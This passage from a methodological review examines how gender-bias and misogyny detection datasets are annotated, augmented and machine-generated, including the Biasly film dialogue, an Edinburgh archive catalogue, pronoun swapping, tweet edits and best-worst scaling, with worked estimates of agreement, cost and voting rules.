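2. **Type.** If yes, which of the twelve types does it contain? An annotator could choose several.
3. **Severity.** How bad is it? The annotator moved a slider with no numbers on it, and the software recorded a score from 0 to 1,000.
4. **Rewrite.** Can a small edit remove or reduce the misogyny? If so, the annotator made the edit and scored the new version.

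The instructions encouraged annotators to label dialogue as misogynistic. Unless the text indicated otherwise, annotators were to assume that a man was speaking to or about a woman. Jokes and reclaimed slurs counted as misogynistic. Descriptions of somebody else's misogyny did not, whereas the EXIST competition counts them. Annotators were also to imagine the dialogue in a workplace e-mail and assume the worst about the speaker. An affectionate "my dear" between a couple on screen could therefore count as condescending, so the labels suit a writing assistant for professional e-mail better than a study of how films portray women.

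Whether annotators could rewrite a sentence to remove the bias depended on its main point. In the block quoted above, all three annotators simply deleted "Girl". They judged it impossible to rewrite a remark that hinted a woman must be a lesbian if she had no boyfriend. One annotator partly removed the bias from "We passed her mama around like a baton, man" by changing it to "We all slept with her mama, man", which no longer compares a woman to an object but is still demeaning.

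The annotators produced 2,977 rewrites of 1,985 blocks. Severity averaged 345 for the misogynistic originals and 54 for the rewrites. The difference probably overstates the improvement, because annotators scored their own edits and because the average for the originals includes blocks that nobody could rewrite, which are likely to be among the worst.

For the archive, Lucy Havens and colleagues hired four PhD students with experience in gender studies or archives. Havens, who led the project, was the fifth annotator. A simple script first marked gendered pronouns, gendered roles and occupations, and the annotators corrected its mistakes. Two of the students labelled names and gendered words, while the other two labelled occupations, stereotypes and omissions. Havens applied all of these labels.

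This division meant that each student had to learn only part of the taxonomy. But the second pair of students used different labels from each other, and Havens had time to label only some of the text assigned to them. In much of the rest, a single person therefore decided whether a description contained a stereotype. The five annotators made 76,543 annotations, or 55,260 after the team removed duplicates.

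### An added label and an unused one

Havens and colleagues added the "omission" label because the archivists said in group interviews that they found gender bias in how little the catalogue recorded about women compared with men. The 2019 taxonomy the researchers were adapting had no label for this. Omission became the most common label in the contextual category.

An example from a later workshop, described in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, shows why such gaps matter to archivists. One participant had come across a painting of a couple in which the woman was known only as a "Mrs". Fuller records about her husband eventually revealed who she was, and that her money had helped the couple build their art collection. A search for biased wording would miss a case like this because no word in the catalogue entry is wrong.

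Annotators, by contrast, never used the "non-binary" label. They could apply it only if a description used a non-binary pronoun, title or role for the person, and none did, so the team had to invent an example for the taxonomy. Havens and colleagues stress that non-binary people may well appear in the catalogue, since the label records how cataloguers described people and cannot show how those people saw themselves. Under the same rule, annotators labelled "Elizabeth II" as "unknown" in one description because nothing else in the text indicated her gender. A detector trained on this data has no examples of non-binary wording to learn from.

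### How far the specialists agreed

Annotators answered "yes" in 5,600 of Biasly's 30,000 yes-or-no judgments, and at least one annotator said "yes" to 3,159 blocks. Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, almost the same as the alpha of 0.49 that Guest and colleagues' annotators reached on Reddit comments before discussing their differences.

These figures are enough to estimate how many blocks had a split vote, if the few "unclear" answers are ignored. The share of "yes" judgments is 0.187, so two random judgments would match with probability 0.187² + 0.813², or about 0.70. A kappa of 0.47 then means that about 84% of pairs of judgments on the same block matched. A split vote produces one matching pair and two that don't match, so about 2,400 blocks must have had a split vote.

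| Annotators who said "yes" | Blocks |
|---|---|
| All three | about 760 |
| Two | about 930 |
| One | about 1,470 |
| None | 6,841 |

Sheppard and colleagues counted a block as misogynistic if even one annotator labelled it that way, so nearly half of their positive examples rest on one person's judgment.

Havens and colleagues measured agreement with F1, so their figures are not directly comparable with Biasly's kappa. In *Towards Gender Biased Language Classification*, Havens (2022) explains that she avoided chance-corrected measures because of doubts about their assumptions and interpretation. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 between any two annotators who used each label.

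| Label | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gendered role | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Occupation | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Generalisation | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Omission | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Stereotype | 0.24 | 0.57 |

Agreement on gendered words is between 0.71 and 0.99, while agreement on biased wording is at most 0.57. The gap is real but probably somewhat exaggerated, because the script had already marked the pronouns and roles. When two annotators both leave a correct mark in place, they count as agreeing even though neither found the word themselves.

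Some of the disagreement about bias came from unclear rules. One annotator didn't mark an incomplete name as an omission if the full name appeared anywhere in the collection. Havens and another annotator marked it unless the full name was in the same description. As a result, Havens marked 3,259 omissions that the first annotator did not, while the two agreed on only 1,376. One more sentence in the guidelines, saying how far to look for the full name, could have settled this. The disagreement also suggests that many omission labels mark incomplete names, a much narrower problem than the neglect of women that the archivists had described.

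"Generalisation" caused even more trouble, because annotators confused it with "gendered role". In the worst case, two annotators marked 59 passages between them and agreed on two of them. The team rewrote the definition after annotation ended, while merging the labels.

One annotator also gave labels meanings of her own. She used "empowering", which was meant for reclaimed insults, 80 times for things such as a woman's honours or descriptions of a woman as the active party in a marriage. She labelled men's honours as stereotypes because the catalogue emphasised them so consistently. This is a thoughtful reading of the whole catalogue, but a detector that sees one description at a time would learn from it to treat mentions of men's honours as signs of bias.

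### Detectors trained on Biasly

Sheppard and colleagues trained four pretrained language models on 80% of the blocks and tested them on 10%. The best, DeBERTa, had a precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.73 on the misogynistic class. It classified 83% of the blocks correctly, compared with 68% for a program that labels every block as not misogynistic.

The team also trained the same model, with the same settings, on four social media datasets.

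| Dataset | F1 on the sexist or misogynistic class |
|---|---|
| Samory and colleagues ("call me sexist, but") | 0.79 |
| Biasly | 0.73 |
| EDOS | 0.73 |
| AMI, English part | 0.73 |
| Guest and colleagues | 0.64 |

By this measure, subtle misogyny in films was thus no harder to detect than the misogyny in most of these posts. One reason may be that positives are more common in Biasly (32%) than in the Reddit data (about 10%), which tends to raise F1. The scores also depend on how the models are trained and tested. Guest and colleagues, for example, reported an F1 of only 0.43 for their own weighted model on the Reddit data.

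In the run the team examined closely, DeBERTa wrongly flagged 80 blocks as misogynistic and missed 85 that were. Some of the wrongly flagged blocks were about female animals, and others contained violence unrelated to women. The model also treated "girl" as a sign of misogyny, although annotators objected to the word only when it referred to an adult. This mistake would be hard to avoid because a three-sentence block often doesn't give the person's age.

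Of the 85 blocks the model missed, 69 had a "yes" from only one annotator, 14 from two, and one from all three. The remaining block had an "unclear" vote. If the votes in the test set were distributed as in the whole dataset, the model missed nearly half of the blocks flagged by one annotator, about 15% of those flagged by two, and about 1% of those flagged by all three. Its F1 of 0.73 mostly reflects cases where the annotators disagreed.

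Naming the type of misogyny was much harder. The best model had a macro F1 of 0.47 over the twelve types and got every type right for only 102 of 315 test blocks. Although the dataset was collected for its subtlety, the model did best where the wording was crude. It got every type right for 11 of the 13 blocks that contained "bitch" (85%), but for only 30% of the rest.

Sheppard and colleagues rescaled the severity scores to run from 0 to 1 and trained another model, BERT, to predict them. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.18, compared with about 0.19 for always guessing the average score, so the model had learned little. Nearly all its worst errors were underestimates, often of controlling remarks phrased pleasantly. Perspective's scores did worse than guessing the average, but they measure toxicity in general.

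Models trained on the rewrites did better, at least on simple edits. The best, Alpaca-LoRA, matched an annotator's rewrite exactly 23% of the time. It could change "girl" to "woman" or delete "sweetie", but was worse at verbs, such as replacing "getting her" to do something with "asking her". Sometimes it returned the original sentence unchanged. The team's automatic measure, BLEU, counts the words and phrases shared with the annotator's version. Returning the original barely lowers the score, because the annotators had changed as little as possible. The model's score of about 87 out of 100 is therefore weak evidence that it removes misogyny.

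### Detectors trained on the archive

Havens (2024), in *Recalibrating machine learning for social biases*, trained classifiers on the merged archive labels and concluded that annotation of gender bias can be automated, although the subjectivity of bias makes it hard to generalise any one approach. She used older methods without a pretrained language model so that any bias the classifiers learned to recognise would come from the catalogue alone. The classifier for omissions and stereotypes used only the words in a description, weighted by how distinctive they were, and ignored their order.

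The table compares its F1 with that of the annotators.

| Comparison | Omission | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another, on average | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Annotators with the merged labels, on average | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Basic classifier | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Best classifier | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The classifiers match the merged labels better than the annotators match one another, but this doesn't show that they outperform people, because the classifiers learned from the merged labels while each annotator worked without seeing the others' decisions. The second row is a fairer comparison, but it is also flawed. The merged set kept nearly everything that any annotator had marked as an omission or stereotype, so almost none of an annotator's labels could count as false positives, and the average precision is above 0.99.

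An F1 of 0.84 for stereotypes is surprisingly high, given that the classifier ignores word order and people applied the label so inconsistently. Repeated wording may partly explain the score, since cataloguers often describe items in the same collection in similar words. The descriptions were split into five parts, but it is unclear from the published method whether each collection was kept within one part. If a phrase from a set of slides appears in both training and test data, the classifier only has to recognise the phrase. In the workshop, one participant suspected that a data problem caused the very high counts for a collection of slides, though a colleague thought its colonial-era images explained them. Testing the classifier on entire collections it had not seen would help show whether repetition raised the score.

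The best classifiers used extra input from other programs, which had already marked gendered words, names and occupations. Havens, Hosker and colleagues reported in their 2023 slides, *Collaboration Across the Archival and Computational Sciences*, that gendered words helped most with omissions, and names and occupations with stereotypes. The figures published in 2025 show the reverse, but the differences are less than 0.01 for both labels, so there is no good evidence that either kind of input suits either label better.

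The clearest failure was the classifier for generalisations, which had a precision of 0.65 but a recall of 0.23, for an F1 of 0.34. It missed more than three-quarters of the generalisations. Annotators had also found this label's definition the most confusing.

### What specialist labels cost

The archive project is unusual in reporting enough detail to work out a price. Four people worked 72 hours each at £18.52 an hour:

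4 × 72 × £18.52 = £5,333.76

The students' pay works out at about 22 pence a sentence for 24,474 sentences. This excludes the 86 hours that Havens spent as part of her PhD, which at the students' rate would add £1,593 and bring the cost to about 28 pence. The sentence count is uncertain, because a data statement attached to the same paper gives only 15,419. On that count, the students' pay alone comes to about 35 pence a sentence.

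Labelling the remaining 80% of the catalogue at the same rate would cost about £21,000, a small sum for a research grant but a large one for an archive that already has a backlog of undescribed items.

The price was low partly because the work was quick. The five annotators spent 374 hours in total, and at least two people read each sentence, so each reading took less than half a minute on average. An annotator can correct a pronoun label in that time, but cannot find out whether a description has left out someone's wife.

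Sheppard and colleagues report an hourly rate but not the number of hours worked. If each of their 30,000 judgments took one minute, the labelling would have cost 12,500 Canadian dollars, or 1.25 dollars a block. The rewrites would have taken longer.

### Other sources and other readers

The main advantage of a small team is that members can talk to one another. Biasly's annotators could discuss difficult blocks in a shared chat channel, and nobody had to accept the majority's view. The archive team could trace its disagreements over incomplete names to one annotator's notes. Among hundreds of anonymous crowdworkers, the same disagreements would probably have looked like carelessness.

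Neither project shows how well its labels apply to other text. Sheppard and colleagues say it is unclear how their models would perform on social media or natural speech. Havens and her co-authors left tests on other catalogues to future work. The second gap may matter more, because archives differ in their collections and house style. A classifier that has learned the habits of Edinburgh's cataloguers may be of little use on another city's catalogues.

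The teams were also too small and too similar to represent readers in general. Nine of Biasly's ten annotators answered questions about themselves. Five were 22 and none was over 34. Seven described themselves as queer, bisexual, gay or lesbian, and only one as male. All five archive annotators were women. People with these backgrounds may well notice bias that others miss, which is a good reason to hire them. But a kappa of 0.47 within such a group doesn't show how often a 60-year-old man, or a woman without a degree, would agree with them.

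At the Edinburgh workshop, ten heritage professionals, all from the university whose catalogue had been annotated, discussed a description of Florence Jewel Baillie's newspaper cuttings. The description mentioned her "general interests" and housekeeping, and the annotators had labelled it a stereotype. One participant objected that the label could be a "huge injustice" if housekeeping had been the woman's life's mission. Another thought the label was right but that the problem lay in summarising her reading as "general interests". A third asked why housekeeping wasn't labelled as an occupation. The annotators had followed instructions that limited the occupation label to paid jobs, which excluded much of the work that women in the catalogue had done.

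## Altered sentences, expanded word lists and machine-written examples

Annotators can label only the biased sentences that someone has found. Dataset builders who need more can alter sentences that already have labels, or have people or language models write new ones. This takes little work, and the builders usually know in advance what each label should be. But these examples carry traces of how they were made, and a detector may learn those traces instead of the bias.

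### Swapping pronouns

Doughman and Khreich enlarged their set of 700 sentences about occupations by changing the pronouns. They counted wording such as "his/her" as unbiased because it covers both women and men. Replacing "his/her" with "his" (generic "he") or "her" (generic "she") therefore makes two biased sentences from one unbiased sentence. Replacing "his" with "his/her" turns a biased sentence into an unbiased one.

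Other common augmentation methods replace words with synonyms, or translate a sentence into another language and back. Either can change what the sentence implies about gender. Doughman and Khreich argued that their method avoids this because it changes only one token (a word or similar unit of text). The change therefore determines the right label, and nobody has to annotate the new sentence.

Swapping a pronoun and relabelling the sentence "unbiased" is convincing for a sentence like "A baker must wash his hands", but less so for one with two pronouns. If a program changes only the first pronoun in "A pilot must check his instruments before he takes off", the result still contains a generic "he", although its new label is "unbiased". Swapping also copies labelling mistakes. If annotators wrongly labelled "A plumber said he had found the ring" as generic "he", the label on the version with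 "she" will be wrong too.

Doughman and Khreich report 3,510 sentences in total, but their counts of 700 original and 2,400 augmented sentences add up to only 3,100. They don't explain the other 410, so anyone who uses the files should count the sentences and check for duplicates.

Swapping does have one advantage over collecting text from the web, where "she" may occur mostly with nurses and "he" mostly with plumbers. A detector trained on such text could learn to judge a sentence by the occupation it mentions. If the dataset contains every version of each sentence, the occupation no longer predicts the label, although the presence of a slash does.

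| Sentence | Correct label | Label from the rule "biased unless there is a slash" |
|---|---|---|
| "A baker must wash his hands." | Biased | Biased |
| "A baker must wash her hands." | Biased | Biased |
| "A baker must wash his/her hands." | Not biased | Not biased |
| "A baker must wash their hands." | Not biased | Biased |

Swapping produces sentences like the first three, and a detector that looks only for a slash classifies all three correctly. It would have a perfect F1 on a test set made in the same way, but it would be useless on ordinary text because it would flag the fourth sentence and nearly everything else. A slightly better rule, which flags "his" or "her" unless it is part of a slashed pair, classifies all four correctly but also flags "My baker burnt his hand".

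To rule out both shortcuts, the unbiased examples need to include sentences with "their" and sentences in which "his" refers to a particular man. Many of the candidates that Hitti and colleagues' labellers rejected should use "his" in this way.

A builder who divides the data into training and test sets also has to keep each original sentence and all its variants in the same set. If the "his" version of the baker sentence is in the training set and the "her" version is in the test set, a detector can label the second correctly just by memorising the first, since they differ by one word and have the same label. If the builder assigns sentences at random, with 80% for training, this will be possible for about 80% of the biased test sentences that have one such counterpart. Because variants are so similar, 3,510 sentences derived from 700 originals also provide much less independent evidence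 than 3,510 unrelated sentences would.

### Growing a word list

Doughman and Khreich expanded lists of words instead of sentences for the two subtypes they thought a lexicon could handle. The list for explicit marking of sex began with 86 terms from a United Nations guide. They used word embeddings to find 100 neighbours for each term, or 8,600 in total. The neighbours of "policeman" are likely to include "fireman", which belongs on the list, but also "constable" and "burglar", which don't. They therefore kept only the neighbours that contained the letters "man". The final list has 145 terms, so if that includes the original 86, the search added only 59.

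The substring rule makes mistakes in both directions.

| | Marks a person's sex | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "man" | "fireman", "saleswoman" | "manager", "human", "demand", "Germany" |
| Does not contain "man" | "policemen", "waitress", "landlady" | "constable", "burglar" |

The rule wrongly admits some words, such as "manager", but a person reading the list can easily delete them. Wrongly excluded words are a bigger problem because they aren't on the list to be noticed. A program could automatically restore plurals such as "policemen", but not "waitress" or "actress". Both appear in the United Nations' *Guidelines for gender-inclusive language in English* as examples of the few English nouns that are specifically feminine.

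Doughman and Khreich took new words such as "man-bread" from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define a word and other users vote the definition up or down. They cut about two million entries to roughly 25,000, then 2,500 and finally 500, partly by using the up-votes.

Up-votes are a doubtful guide to which coinages matter. Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2017), in *Emo, Love, and God*, analysed a complete copy of the site from July 2016, with about 2.7 million definitions. Definitions with many up-votes also tended to have many down-votes, which suggests that the totals depend more on how many people see an entry than on how good it is. Requiring a minimum number of up-votes would exclude many of the recent coinages this list is meant to capture, because few people have had time to see them.

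Votes also don't show that people use a word. Nguyen and colleagues gave crowdworkers a sample of definitions, and the workers didn't know the meaning given in about 80% of the top-ranked ones (excluding names and mere opinions). One definition in the sample defines "coffee" as "a person who is coughed upon", and people may well vote for such a joke without ever repeating it. A coinage that never occurs in real text does a lexicon little harm, but it doesn't help detect bias.

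Voters may also slightly disfavour offensive entries, which a list of biased terms might especially need. Crowdworkers ranked three definitions of the same word from 1 (least offensive) to 3 (most offensive). The top-voted definitions averaged 1.95, and randomly chosen ones 2.11. The difference is statistically significant but small, so this is probably a minor fault compared with the bias towards well-known entries.

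### Editing the sexism out of tweets

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to remove the sexism from sexist messages while changing as little as possible. Each original and its edited version form a pair with nearly the same words but opposite labels.

They first needed messages that were reliably sexist. Their main new source was a set of 3,826 tweets from 2008 to 2019 containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". They removed the phrase before annotators labelled the tweets, leaving text such as "please tell me why all women suck at driving". In a pilot study, annotators who saw the phrase had taken it as a disclaimer and assumed that whatever followed was sexist, so the labels would have partly reflected the disclaimer. A detector trained on the full tweets could also have learned to look for the phrase, which is rare in other sexist text.

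Hiding the phrase mattered because many of the tweets were harmless without it. Annotators judged 773 of 1,280 sampled tweets (60%) to be sexist.

The annotators were crowdworkers who had passed a short test. They judged separately whether a message was sexist in what it said and in how it said it. To define sexist content, Samory and colleagues collected 764 statements from psychological questionnaires about attitudes to women and men, and derived four categories from some of them:

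- expectations about how women or men should behave
- stereotypes and comparisons
- endorsement of inequality
- denial of inequality, or rejection of feminism

Five people judged each message, and it counted as sexist if at least three of them said it was. By this standard, many older labels were wrong. Only 278 of 678 tweets from Waseem and Hovy's sexist class still counted as sexist, as did only 183 of 678 tweets that Jha and Mamidi had collected as benevolent sexism. One tweet that lost its label wished that Kat, a cooking-show contestant, would be hit by a bus, which is abusive but not a comment about women.

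Crowdworkers then edited the sexist messages. They saw whether each message was labelled sexist for its content or its phrasing, and which category most annotators had chosen. The edited version had to make sense and no longer be sexist. For example, the instructions suggested editing "women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or by changing "smart" to "tall". The second edit is useful because it keeps the comparison between women and men, so a detector can't treat every such comparison as sexist.

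The workers produced 2,247 edits of 1,303 messages, at 20 cents per edit. Annotators judged 2.3% of the edits to be still sexist, and the researchers discarded those. If five people checked each edit at the usual six cents per judgment, writing and checking an edit cost 50 cents, or about $1,120 for the full set. Detectors trained on some of these edits performed better on others, so the money seems well spent.

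All the edits turn sexist text into non-sexist text, so they supply better negative examples but no new positive ones. The method therefore does not reduce the shortage of biased text.

A detector can also learn editors' habits. An easy way to make a sexist tweet non-sexist is to replace "women" with "people". When Samory and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on data that included edits, "people" became its strongest sign that a tweet was not sexist, with a weight of −1.77, compared with −1.11 without the edits. They rightly regarded this as an improvement on the original data, where "kat" was among the strongest signs. But "people" is partly a trace of the editing, which makes this similar to the slash problem. They had foreseen this risk and let edits make up only half of the non-sexist training examples.

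Language models can make such edits more cheaply than people, but perhaps not as well. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) measured how useful model-written edits are for detecting harmful language and found that human edits were better. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the comparison would need to be repeated before anyone building a dataset relied on it.

### Machine-written sentences, ranked by people

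A language model can also write the biased sentences. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write 1,000 English texts ranging from neutral to openly prejudiced. They gave it short "seed" sentences to complete or rewrite, with a few examples of the kind of text they wanted. Some seeds contained a stereotype, some mentioned gender without one, and others did not mention gender. Given "The climbers failed to reach the peak of the mountain", the model made the climbers male and blamed their failure on competitiveness.

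Hada and colleagues needed several attempts to get usable text from the model. In early rounds, seeds that mentioned gender mostly produced blunt claims about what women can't do. In about 40% of the outputs, the model added bias at the expense of coherence, as in the explanation that an item came in bubble wrap "because the woman had delicate hands". The model also copied the sentence structure of the examples it had seen. They responded by choosing less obvious seeds and varying the examples, but they acknowledge that some of these problems remain.

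For the best-worst scaling, annotators picked the most and the least negatively biased of four texts at a time. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. If A is the most biased of A, B, C and D, and D the least, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. Comparing texts also avoids a common problem with rating scales, where one person's 7 may be another person's 4.

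Each text appeared in eight different sets of four, and two or three people judged each set, so a text received between 16 and 24 judgments. Its score is

score = (times chosen as most biased − times chosen as least biased) / times judged

This runs from −1 to 1. The researchers converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to adding 1 and dividing by 2. The table shows the calculation for three invented sentences with 24 judgments each.

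| Sentence | Most biased | Least biased | Score | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are too emotional to lead." | 20 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| "She took forever to get ready." | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "The clay dried overnight." | 0 | 18 | −0.75 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.50 does not mean that a sentence is half biased. It means that annotators chose it as the most biased as often as the least, which depends on the other sentences in the dataset. If all 1,000 texts had been openly hostile, the mildest of them would still have scored near 0. A builder who wants yes-or-no labels therefore has to choose a cut-off by reading the texts. Hada and colleagues divided theirs into three groups in this way:

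| Score | Texts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.316 | 364 | Mostly neutral |
| 0.316 to 0.579 | 248 | Mentions of gender without an explicit stereotype, and some neutral texts |
| 0.579 to 1 | 388 | Mostly explicit stereotypes and comparisons of women and men |

Even the top group contains debatable cases. One text, with a score of 0.65, describes a kind grandfather who told his grandsons that boys don't cry. The prejudice is the grandfather's, and the narrator seems to disapprove of it. The *Biasly* instructions exempt descriptions of somebody else's misogyny, so a similar sentence about women would not count as misogynistic.

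To check reliability, the researchers randomly split the judgments on each set into two halves, calculated a ranking of all the texts from each half and compared the two. Over 100 splits, the average correlation was about 0.86. This is high for a subjective question, partly because the texts vary so widely. Nearly everyone will rank an openly sexist claim above a sentence about a vase, and many such easy comparisons will produce a high correlation even if people disagree about the texts in between. All 20 annotators worked at Microsoft Research India, so the correlation is weak evidence of how readers elsewhere would rank the texts.

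Another possible shortcut for a detector is to recognise which of two source datasets a text resembles. The stereotyped seeds came from StereoSet and the neutral ones from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects in everyday events. Every text generated from a stereotyped seed ended up in the top group, while most texts from neutral seeds did not.

### Machine-written training data since 2025

To get more examples of the five rarest classes in EDOS, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations on real posts. They asked it to keep the same sexist intent and use the informal style of Reddit or Gab, and in one version they also included the definition of the class in the prompt. They trained three models, combined their votes, and tested the result on the human-written posts from the competition. The table gives macro F1.

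| Training data | Sexist or not | Category | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDOS posts only | 0.860 | 0.703 | 0.521 |
| With variations, no definition in the prompt | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.560 |
| With variations, definition in the prompt | 0.877 | 0.728 | 0.602 |

Every test post was written by a person, so the gains are good evidence that machine-written examples can help a detector classify human writing. Definitions made no real difference to the yes-or-no task but helped with the 11-class task.

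The size of the gain on the 11 classes is less certain. The test set has only 14 condescending explanations, and Khan and colleagues report that the version with definitions recognised eight more of them than their baseline. If the F1 for this class rose as much as its recall, this class alone would add about 0.05 to macro F1, most of the total gain of 0.08.

Like sentences with swapped pronouns, the variations keep the labels of the original posts, but these labels are much less reliable. For eight of the 14 condescending explanations in the test set, the three human annotators had each chosen a different class. If the training posts are similar, GPT-4o was often writing new examples of a category that people could not agree on.

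Text for testing language models is easier to generate because the builder controls its structure. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) introduced SynthBias, for which GPT-4o wrote at least ten sentences for each chosen pair of occupations, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. The researchers then doubled the set by swapping the pronouns. SynthBias is modelled on WinoBias and is unsuitable for training a bias detector for the same reason that WinoBias is.

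Texts that people write to order are less uniform than generated ones, but still somewhat artificial. For ProText, Kotek and colleagues dropped combinations such as "mom" with "he" because the writers found them confusing and often produced inconsistent texts.

Reaj and colleagues (2026) found the clearest sign that generated sentences differ from ordinary writing. They reused the *Fifty Shades of Bias* prompts to generate 1,800 English sentences and counted about 90% as potentially biased, a far higher share than in any of their searches of real text. But the sentences were often repetitive and simplistic, and covered a narrow range of topics.

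They also trained a model on the original 1,000 texts and used it to score Bengali YouTube comments. On generated texts not used in training, its scores correlated at 0.85 with human scores. But when the researchers read the 100 comments it scored as most biased, they found only 21 that were biased. A classifier trained on CORGI-PM, whose sentences were written by people, did better, with 36 of 100 flagged comments confirmed. Both models were trained on tidy sentences in another language and tested on colloquial Bengali comments, so the test can't show how much of the failure is due to machine writing. However, the model trained on generated texts did worse even though its test was easier, since the researchers checked only the comments it scored highest.

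A more direct test would be to train a program to tell machine-generated sentences from human-written ones on the same subjects. If it succeeds easily, a bias detector trained on a mixture of the two could learn that difference too, especially if most of the biased examples are generated and most of the unbiased ones are human-written.

Reaj and colleagues also tried using generated texts as search queries to find biased sentences written by people. They took the 100 most biased texts in *Fifty Shades of Bias* and searched 10 million Bengali sentences for those closest in meaning. About 10% of the 200 results they checked were biased, although their summary table gives 18% of 250. Both figures are far below the 90% for generation, but the sentences found this way have none of the patterns typical of a language model's output. A similar search of English text might find more, because the queries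 and the sentences would be in the same language.

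## Who labels, and what happens when they disagree

Whether the sentences in a dataset are collected or created for it, people have to decide which ones are biased, and they often disagree. The dataset's builder can try to prevent disagreement with detailed instructions, settle it by a vote, or publish the conflicting labels. This choice can double the number of texts labelled biased in the same collection.

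### One guideline for everyone, or every answer kept

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to label subjective text. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's builder writes down one view of what counts as, say, hate speech, and every annotator applies it, whatever their own opinion. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a survey. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies how readers differ needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but they object to datasets whose builders never chose between them, because the labels then neither apply one view consistently nor record a range of views that anyone can interpret.

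In one experiment, 60 annotators were randomly split into three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
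| Say whether it meets the criteria, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. A dataset builder who gives annotators only a sentence or two about sexism is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, even if the question sounds objective. The posts came from a general hate speech collection, so the effect may differ in size for sexism.

Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement is useful because it points to a careless annotator or a gap in the guidelines. In the Edinburgh archive project, for instance, one more sentence about incomplete names could have settled many disputes. Prescriptive annotation also puts the dataset builder's view in writing, so others can challenge it. But a kappa of 0.78 shows only that 20 people understood the same instructions, not that they agreed with them. If the guidelines accept "girl" for an adult woman,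 an annotator who finds the word demeaning has to label it harmless, and the dataset does not record the objection.

Perspectivism is the view that such objections belong in the data. Röttger and colleagues cite Valerio Basile and co-authors, who called in 2021 for a "perspectivist turn". Perspectivists think conflicting labels may all be valid, so builders should publish each annotator's answers separately. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) make the same case about sexism labels, because they think annotators often disagree when they perceive sexism differently. Separate labels show which texts are contested and allow a detector to learn the views of different groups.

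Keeping each annotator's label separate can also hide mistakes. If one annotator in six calls a tweet sexist, that person may have noticed something the others missed or may have pressed the wrong button. The published labels look the same in either case, and agreement scores don't help tell them apart, since low agreement no longer counts as a fault.

### What the voting rule did to *Biasly*

*Biasly*, the film dialogue dataset, mixes the two approaches. Sheppard and colleagues wrote prescriptive guidelines with their annotators' help but didn't require the annotators to agree. To train a detector, they needed a single label for each three-sentence block, so they counted a block as misogynistic if any of its three annotators said it was. They chose this rule to catch the subtlest cases and to stop a majority from overriding a minority.

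This rule makes 3,159 of the 10,000 blocks misogynistic. The annotators gave 5,600 "yes" votes in all, which is enough to put limits on what a majority rule would have produced. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of blocks with one, two and three "yes" votes. Then

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ = 3,159

n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ = 5,600

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

n₂ + 2n₃ = 2,441

A majority rule would label n₂ + n₃ blocks misogynistic, which equals 2,441 − n₃. This count is highest, at 2,441, if no block had three "yes" votes. It is lowest, at 1,221, if n₃ is 1,220, its largest possible value, and n₂ is 1. The rule would therefore label between 12% and 24% of the blocks misogynistic. Based on the vote totals estimated earlier from Fleiss' kappa, the share is about 17%.

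| Rule | Misogynistic blocks | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "yes" | 3,159 | 32% |
| At least two | about 1,690 | 17% |
| All three | about 760 | 8% |

Under the "at least one" rule, bias that only one annotator notices still counts, but one "yes" also outweighs two "no" answers in about 1,470 blocks. The rule's effect on accuracy depends on how often annotators flag harmless texts and how often they miss bias. Suppose each annotator independently says "yes" to 5% of harmless texts by mistake and notices a certain subtle kind of bias 40% of the time.

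| Rule | Harmless texts labelled biased | Subtly biased texts labelled biased |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three annotators | 14% | 78% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 35% |
| Any of six annotators | 26% | 95% |

Labelling a text as biased when any one of three annotators flags it suits a writing assistant, because the user can ignore a bad suggestion. A majority rule is better suited to software that deletes posts. Under an "any" rule, hiring more annotators also raises the number of texts labelled biased, so the percentages of biased texts found by teams of different sizes aren't comparable.

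Sheppard and colleagues suspect that their detector would have scored better under a majority rule, since most of the misogynistic blocks it missed had only one "yes" vote. They are probably right, but a higher score would not by itself mean a better detector, because the rule would remove many of the hardest positive examples from the test.

### Six readers for every tweet

The EXIST competition has published every annotator's label since 2023. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,065 crowdworkers labelled 10,034 English and Spanish tweets. Each tweet had six annotators, a woman and a man from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or over). The annotators followed guidelines written by two experts on gender.

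Some of the annotators' disagreement may come from those guidelines. A tweet that criticises sexism counts as a "yes", but one of the "no" examples is a tweet that refuses to debate anyone who says "feminazi", which looks like criticism of sexist language. Two annotators who agree about sexism could still label a similar tweet differently.

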